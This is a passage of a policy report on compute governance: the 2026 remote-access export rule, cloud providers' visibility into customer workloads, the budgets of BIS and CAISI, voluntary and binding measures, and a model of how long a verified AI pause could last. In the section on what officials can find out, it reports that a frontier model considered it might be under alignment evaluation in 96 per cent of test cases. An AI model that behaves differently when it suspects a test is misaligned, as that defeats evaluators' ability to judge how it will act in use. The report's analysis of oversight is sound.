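TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 comes to 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the cut-off equalled roughly 16,000 H100s.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That same month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. A replacement went to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, but BIS withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

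Some members of Congress want to change the underlying statute through the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority beyond exports to remote access. The House passed the bill in September 2024, but it lapsed in the Senate. The House passed a new version in January 2026.

Meanwhile, BIS began to consider direct sales of some older chips to China case by case. The policy covers chips below 21,000 TPP, including Nvidia's H200, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It also includes limited KYC rules, which apply only to exports under the policy. The buyer must screen remote users, and the applicant must list any from China or seven other places.

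### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced a general rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later (BIS, 2026). It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public comments on it. According to the agency's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

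BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still regulates the chip rather than the rental. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the sale, its owner or operator may need a licence to keep using the chips this way. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

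A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

About 300 GB200s would also reach the limit. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s could perform the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of DeepSeek-V3's training in about 127 days. The limit therefore allows useful work but makes frontier training impractical, since a run of Grok 4's size would take more than 50 years. The limit applies to the combined computing power of data centres networked to work as one.

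The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

Overseas data centres and chip exporters must investigate who their customers are, including who owns them indirectly. That is much of what the unfinished 2024 KYC rule would have required of American cloud companies. However, a chip that stays in the United States is never exported, so a Chinese company that rents it appears to fall outside the new licence duty. The KYC rule would have covered such rentals.

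### Six years of delay beside the growth of compute

The last column gives the AI compute sold worldwide since the start of 2022. The final figure is based on the assumption that sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Measure | Issued | Took effect | Compute sold by the date of issue, in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for a KYC rule | January 2021 | No final rule by March 2025 | Before the count begins |
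| Proposed KYC rule | January 2024 | Not final by March 2025 | 1.6 million |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Never enforced, rescinded in November 2026 | 6.9 million |
| Remote-access rule | November 2026 | Within days | about 46 million |

The first general rule on remote access came seventy months after the 2021 order. If Nvidia's installed compute kept growing at its average rate of 2.3-fold a year, it rose about 130-fold in that time. The compute sold has risen almost 30-fold since the KYC proposal.

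These multiples measure how much companies built while no general rule applied, but they don't show how much harder enforcement became. The delay matters most for deals already running. Overseas data centres that were serving covered customers above the limit before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS may have to break up arrangements that it could have prevented with an earlier rule.

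Rapid growth in compute also explains little of the delay. The department missed its first deadline in 2021, before the boom in chip sales. Later, the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule and withdrew its first replacement.

### What a provider can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find out what they know about their customers.

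| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it shows | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer claims to be | Often |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the work resembles training or inference | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
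| How busy each chip and its memory are | At some providers | The same, in more detail | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code, training data and settings | Not normally | Which model the customer is training, and on what | The provider does not normally look |

Billing records are the most useful of these for enforcing a compute threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, a customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A customer with a tenth of those chip-hours could not have trained such a model there, even at full utilisation. The records cannot show whether the larger customer did one large training run or many small ones.

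Network patterns help distinguish training from inference. Large training runs keep thousands of chips steadily busy, move data between them in regular patterns and exchange little with the internet, while inference involves responding to a stream of outside requests. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software used data on more than 3,000 jobs to distinguish ten types of neural network with 95 per cent accuracy.

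That may not be accurate enough. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, ten of them reportable training runs, and its software misclassifies 5 per cent of the reportable runs and 5 per cent of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the reportable runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five in six reports would be false. Conditions in a commercial cloud are also messier than in the experiment. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers ask customers to declare their workloads and investigate doubtful cases before telling a regulator.

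Providers do not normally inspect a customer's code or data, so they cannot tell whether a model learned from dangerous biological data or passed a safety test. Some newer chips have a sealed mode that might let a customer prove one such fact without revealing anything else. As of 2024, developers had not yet shown that this works in commercial use.

### Providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

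Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud providers much as they use banks against money laundering. Providers would help protect models from theft and keep records of which customers use large amounts of compute. They would verify customers' claims and cut off those who break the rules.

A developer might tell its provider that it is training several small models, each below the reporting threshold. The provider would compare that claim with the chip-hours and network traffic, and alert the regulator only if they did not match. It could also withhold a very large cluster until the developer proved it had notified the government of its plans. Providers already suspend accounts, so this kind of enforcement needs no new technology. Blocking one model would be harder, because the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data.

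Critics' objections to the 2024 KYC proposal also apply to this plan, though not always as strongly. A US duty to report on European customers could conflict with EU privacy law, and European judges have already struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues reply that only a few companies use enough compute to matter, and that privacy law protects people more than companies. This answer works for their plan, but not for the government's proposal, which covered all foreign customers of the services concerned. Those services included domain name resolution and content delivery, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

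The cost of identity checks depends on how many customers they cover. Thorough checks on a few dozen companies that rent thousands of chips would cost far less than basic checks on every foreign account. Many providers asked new customers for little more than an email address and a payment method, and many companies told the Commerce Department that compliance would be expensive. Some also doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers.

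Providers' commercial conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. Google and Meta would have to report on themselves, and Microsoft and Amazon would have to report on developers in which they have invested billions. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for just over half of the compute that the five largest developers used at the end of 2025, and most of the compute these three used belonged to their own companies. Heim and colleagues propose protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers and direct inspections. Under those measures, the regulator would do much of the checking that the plan was supposed to give to providers.

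Customers might also divide their work among several providers. Heim and colleagues think this is impractical for frontier training, because a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below a threshold set just above current models. Their argument depends on a high threshold, but the November rule's limit is low. DeepSeek-V3's training cluster exceeded that limit by a factor of less than three, so investigators cannot assume that splitting the work is impractical.

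### Cloud rules outside the United States

Heim and colleagues also warn that customers could move to countries with weaker rules. The EU AI Act places its duties on companies that offer AI models and systems, so it does not require a provider that only rents out chips to report a customer's training run. Other EU laws require cloud companies to manage cybersecurity risks, and data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. The UK's 2018 network security regulations also cover cloud services, but neither they nor these other EU laws require providers to report who is training a large model.

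China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to check users' real identities for many online services and to assist security agencies. Chinese cloud providers may therefore know more about their customers' identities than American providers do, but the law does not tie these checks to the amount of compute a customer uses.

The November rule partly addresses the concern about customers moving, because its licence requirement applies to American chips in any country. It does not cover data centres that use only Chinese technology, but Huawei's entire 2025 output was equivalent to only about 530,000 H100s.

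### The enforcement record

Most renting was probably legal before November 2026, so a lack of prosecutions for it is weak evidence of how well BIS enforces the law. But the legal status of earlier data centre deals that gave Chinese companies remote access is disputed, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about it "contestable".

One of the better documented rentals was in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that the telecoms company Indosat had bought. If the chips were GB200s, they came to about 5,800 H100e, nearly eight times the new limit. Nobody has published a reliable total for such rentals.

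In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s they had exported, or tried to export, to China. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or a twentieth of the more than 100,000 that Grunewald and Fist estimate were smuggled into China in 2024. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links to the outlet's investigation into more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. That would buy about 230,000 chips at the same price, though some of the sales may have been legal.

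According to the Compute Law Blog, the maximum civil penalty per violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The fixed sum would buy only about 12 H100s, so only the second limit seriously deters large shipments. For a rental, lawyers may dispute whether the deal's value is a few months' rent or the price of all the chips.

The new rule has no enforcement record yet. To build a case, BIS has to show that a seller or data centre operator knew who the customer was, and much of the evidence will be in contracts and billing records held abroad.

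## Staff, money and information available to regulators

Oversight of AI depends on whether agencies have enough people to enforce the rules, and on whether companies have to answer their questions.

### Budgets and staff in the United States

BIS enforces export controls on AI chips. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department. The table gives their resources by fiscal year. Each fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year. The compute figures are for 31 December, three months into each fiscal year, and the last is a projection.

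| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $191 million | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| BIS enforcement posts | 247 | — | 299 | 669 |
| NIST budget for AI | — | $51 million | $56 million | $73 million |
| NIST posts for AI | — | 81 | 93 | 127 |
| AI compute sold since 2022, in H100e | 1.6 million | 6.9 million | about 20 million | about 52 million |

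The 2024 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) implies the same total for 2025, and Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026) gives the later totals. The NIST figures come from the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* and cover all its AI work, of which CAISI is a small part.

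Between fiscal 2024 and 2026, BIS's budget grew by 23 per cent and its enforcement posts by 21 per cent, while the compute sold grew about twelvefold. The comparison is only rough, because much of BIS's budget goes to work unrelated to chips, such as investigating steel imports and banning Chinese software from cars. Its workload also depends on the number of suspicious deals rather than the amount of compute sold, since a smuggled GB200 takes no more work to investigate than a less powerful H100.

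Caseloads are a better measure. According to the bureau, BIS enforcement agents had an average of 26 cases and 19 further leads each in 2025, far more than agents at comparable agencies. The head of BIS, Kessler (2026), told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that enforcement was "spread too thin". If the number of agents grew in proportion to the posts requested for 2027 and the number of cases and leads stayed the same, each agent would have about 20 instead of 45. The request would also raise the number of enforcement officials stationed overseas from 25 to 65. The caseload figures support Kessler's complaint, though he had reason to stress the shortage because he was asking for money.

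Congress gave BIS $44 million of the extra $112 million it requested for 2026. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million, most of what BIS requested. The committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), was still awaiting debate on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. BIS made its 2027 request in April, seven months before the remote-access rule made it responsible for investigating data centre customers as well.

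Penalties have grown much faster than staff. BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. In the year to July 2026, it announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials over equipment for making chips and a $95 million penalty on Cadence over software for designing them. These cases show that BIS can impose heavy penalties with a small staff, but they are little evidence of how many smaller violations it misses.

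### The US testing centre

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, so the federal government had no such centre when the boom in chip sales started. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026. The think tank IFP counts about $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of the work the administration has assigned to it, and $84 million for all of it. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, though a later presentation, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), lists the request as $28 million. Either amount would pay for the minimal version.

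In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. The bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

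NIST aims to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 if it receives its full budget request, but only four without the increase. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 23 new models above 10²⁶ FLOP that year. Eight reports would cover about a third of them, even if none dealt with older or smaller models.

Besides its money problems, the centre has had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's own director took over temporarily, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House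 office. Some critics fear that politics will now influence the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

The centre has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and remains active. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

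### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's $10 million. Britain has no developer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic, so the gap has little to do with how much AI compute each country's companies own. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing AI if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does.

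The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal position of the four bodies, because the Commission can now enforce the EU AI Act against developers. CAISI has no comparable powers. Regulation is not among the aims it listed in a March 2026 presentation (NIST, 2026), which include helping American AI to spread, protecting it from adversaries and tracking competition with China.

An agency's budget is therefore a poor measure of its authority. With $80 million a year, CAISI could test many more models, but it still could not compel a developer to provide one.

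### What officials can find out

The EU and California require developers of the largest models to report to officials. The US federal government has had no equivalent requirement since President Trump revoked the 2023 order, so CAISI depends on agreements with developers to test closed models.

Such agreements can give officials access to models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute described testing a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, officials will learn less from early access about how it will behave in use.

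Access has also been uneven within governments. According to IFP, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still did not have Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it, though the model could carry out large cyberattacks on its own. The White House set up a task force days after the release. Officials could have prepared sooner, because experts had warned for more than a year that models were approaching this level.

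BIS has investigative powers, but they cover a narrower subject. It checks whether foreign buyers are genuine and whether goods have reached the declared user. An inspector can confirm that chips are in the right building without learning what anyone is training on them.

Governments know little about how much AI compute their countries have. The public totals come mostly from Epoch AI. The EU's energy reports from larger data centres are the closest thing to official data, but electricity use alone is not enough to determine how many AI chips a building contains. One of the bills that the House committee approved in June 2026 would direct NIST to improve how data centres' energy and water use are measured, but it would not create a register of chips.

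There is no official count of compute, but Epoch AI's estimates are good enough to show that it is growing several-fold a year. They would, however, be a weak basis for enforcing a limit on a company or a country, because a great deal of hidden compute would fit within their margin of error.

### Public computing power

Officials and independent researchers need their own compute to check developers' findings. In 2025, companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' survey. Obernolte warned that advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

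In 2024 the US government began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource to give more researchers and students access to computing power and data, and a House committee voted 29–0 to make it permanent. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, reports that a new centre will help to expand researchers' access. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the government has also pledged $5 billion for AI in publicly funded science, though overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. The pledge is a tenth of what OpenAI's president expected the company to spend on compute in 2026.

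A regulator needs far less than that, because it tests models instead of training them. In IFP's $84 million budget, compute is 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads, or just under $6 million. At $3 an hour, that would rent about 220 H100s for a year, a third of the capacity of the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI in 2020. Most of the budget would pay for staff. Someone has to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether the model failed because the task was too hard or because the test was faulty.

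Limited public compute is a bigger problem for researchers who want to study how large models learn, because they have to train models themselves. With a few hundred chips, they could only train models far smaller than those at the frontier.

### Binding rules and voluntary promises

Governments have added many measures since 2023, but only some of them oblige companies to do anything.

| Measure | Binding? | What it gives officials |
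|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Notices, incident reports, power to evaluate models and impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Published safety information and incident reports |
| BIS remote-access rule | Yes | Licence applications for chips that serve large Chinese customers |
| CAISI's testing of closed models | No | Access under agreements with developers |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No | Promises of internal safety teams and outside audits |
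| Federal bills of December 2026 | Not yet law | A regulator that could block dangerous models |

President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under the September accord. By early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. A month later it set deadlines, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. The deadlines still make the accord easier to judge, because outsiders will be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor.

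The federal bills would go much further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model's release. Another draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

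A federal law could also weaken oversight. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan were working on a draft that would have written CAISI into law and overridden many state AI laws. This could have freed developers from binding state duties while leaving CAISI better established but without powers of its own. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

### Oversight of a concentrated industry

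Five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and three developers made more than half of the models on Epoch AI's 2025 list of the largest. A regulator of frontier AI can therefore cover much of the industry by studying a few companies closely. It could assign a team to every leading developer, whereas aviation or banking regulators with thousands of firms to supervise have to rely on samples.

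The same concentration gives the companies power over their regulators. The companies know things about their models that nobody else does, and competition gives them a reason to keep those things secret. If one of three leading developers withdrew from voluntary testing, officials would lose information about a large share of frontier models, whereas one withdrawal among thirty developers of similar size would matter much less.

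Companies can also outbid the government for staff. NIST's planned research posts pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year, and IFP argues that senior researchers would cost more than the top of the normal federal scale. Among other measures, it proposes a foundation through which industry and philanthropists could support CAISI's work. This would bring in money and expertise quickly, but the centre might hesitate to publish results that embarrassed a donor. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, however, so companies do not always want a weak overseer.

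The law mostly determines whether having few AI developers helps regulators more than it hinders them. The EU can fine a developer that refuses to cooperate, so having few developers mainly saves it work. US federal evaluators have to ask for access, and with fewer developers, each can demand more in return.

### How long a pause could be verified

An international agreement to pause frontier AI would test governments' powers of inspection much harder than any existing law does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such an agreement between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. Both stop work on making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either can cheat by resuming capability work in secret, and the other can respond by resuming its own if it finds out in time.

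The follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. It would progress quickly at first by learning from the leader's ideas, but this would help less as the gap closed. The number of chips in both countries would double every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that started later would have more chips and catch up sooner, even though neither country's official models had changed. After two years of the pause, catching up would take 5.7 months.

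The time available to respond, w, determines how closely the countries must watch each other. If monitoring exposes a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance of catching it in time is:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating without being caught in time. A cheat who is caught ends up in the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 32 per cent:

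0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

This requires m to be at least 0.383 ÷ w. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. The table shows how the cost rises as the pause goes on.

| Months into the pause | Time to respond, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
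| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of inspections reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the pause, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Even before then, monitoring only makes cheating not worth the risk, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

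How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The agreement lasts only 10.9 months if a country needs two months to restart its programme, or if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If the countries have equal compute but one is still six months behind, the follower could catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement would never be worth the baseline cost. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months.

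The payoffs and costs are illustrative, and Gan does not present 18.9 months as a forecast. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, even though in the same simulation a leader that waited out a three-year pause would still be first to build AI that outperforms the best human scientists. If the payoffs reflect the much higher risk of catastrophe in the scenario the model is based on, the leader prefers waiting to racing in response to a breach for the first six months. Its threat to restart is not credible during that time, and the agreement is workable only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

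Two of the assumptions are easier to check against evidence. Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, which matches the leading developers' recent growth but is faster than the growth of the world's stock of compute. Slower growth would give inspectors more time. The model also assumes that every finding is true. In the earlier cloud monitoring example, five in six reports of large training runs were false alarms, and a false alarm during a pause could restart the race.

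Inspectors would also need information that governments rarely have now. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what a regulator must observe to enforce different ways of slowing AI development. A complete pause requires proof that nobody is using compute to train or improve models. A rule that sets minimum shares of compute for safety and customers requires a reliable way to classify every computing job. A cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe requires outside assessors to estimate that risk.

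In this argument, the time to respond shrinks because compute keeps growing during the pause. If the countries also agreed to stop installing chips, and could verify that they had stopped, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months. They would first have to know how many chips each country had.

### Where capacity lags

How well officials can find out who is running a very large job on rented chips, or check a developer's account of its training, now depends heavily on where they work. The EU can demand information from the developer of a large model, which it could not do in 2023. BIS can require overseas data centres to know who their largest customers are. No comparable federal rule covers chips rented inside the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, and no federal agency can make a developer prove how it trained a model.

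Legal authority has grown quickly in Europe and in export control, but much less in federal oversight of American developers. Funding for export enforcement is rising, though caseloads suggest it started too low. Relative to the work governments have taken on, the largest shortfalls are in CAISI's staffing and in what officials know about national compute.

Faster growth in compute did not cause most of these gaps. The White House revoked the reporting rule, and CAISI stopped publishing, for other reasons. Closing the gaps would also cost little compared with the industry's spending. IFP's full budget for CAISI is about 0.01 per cent of what four hyperscalers plan to invest in 2026.
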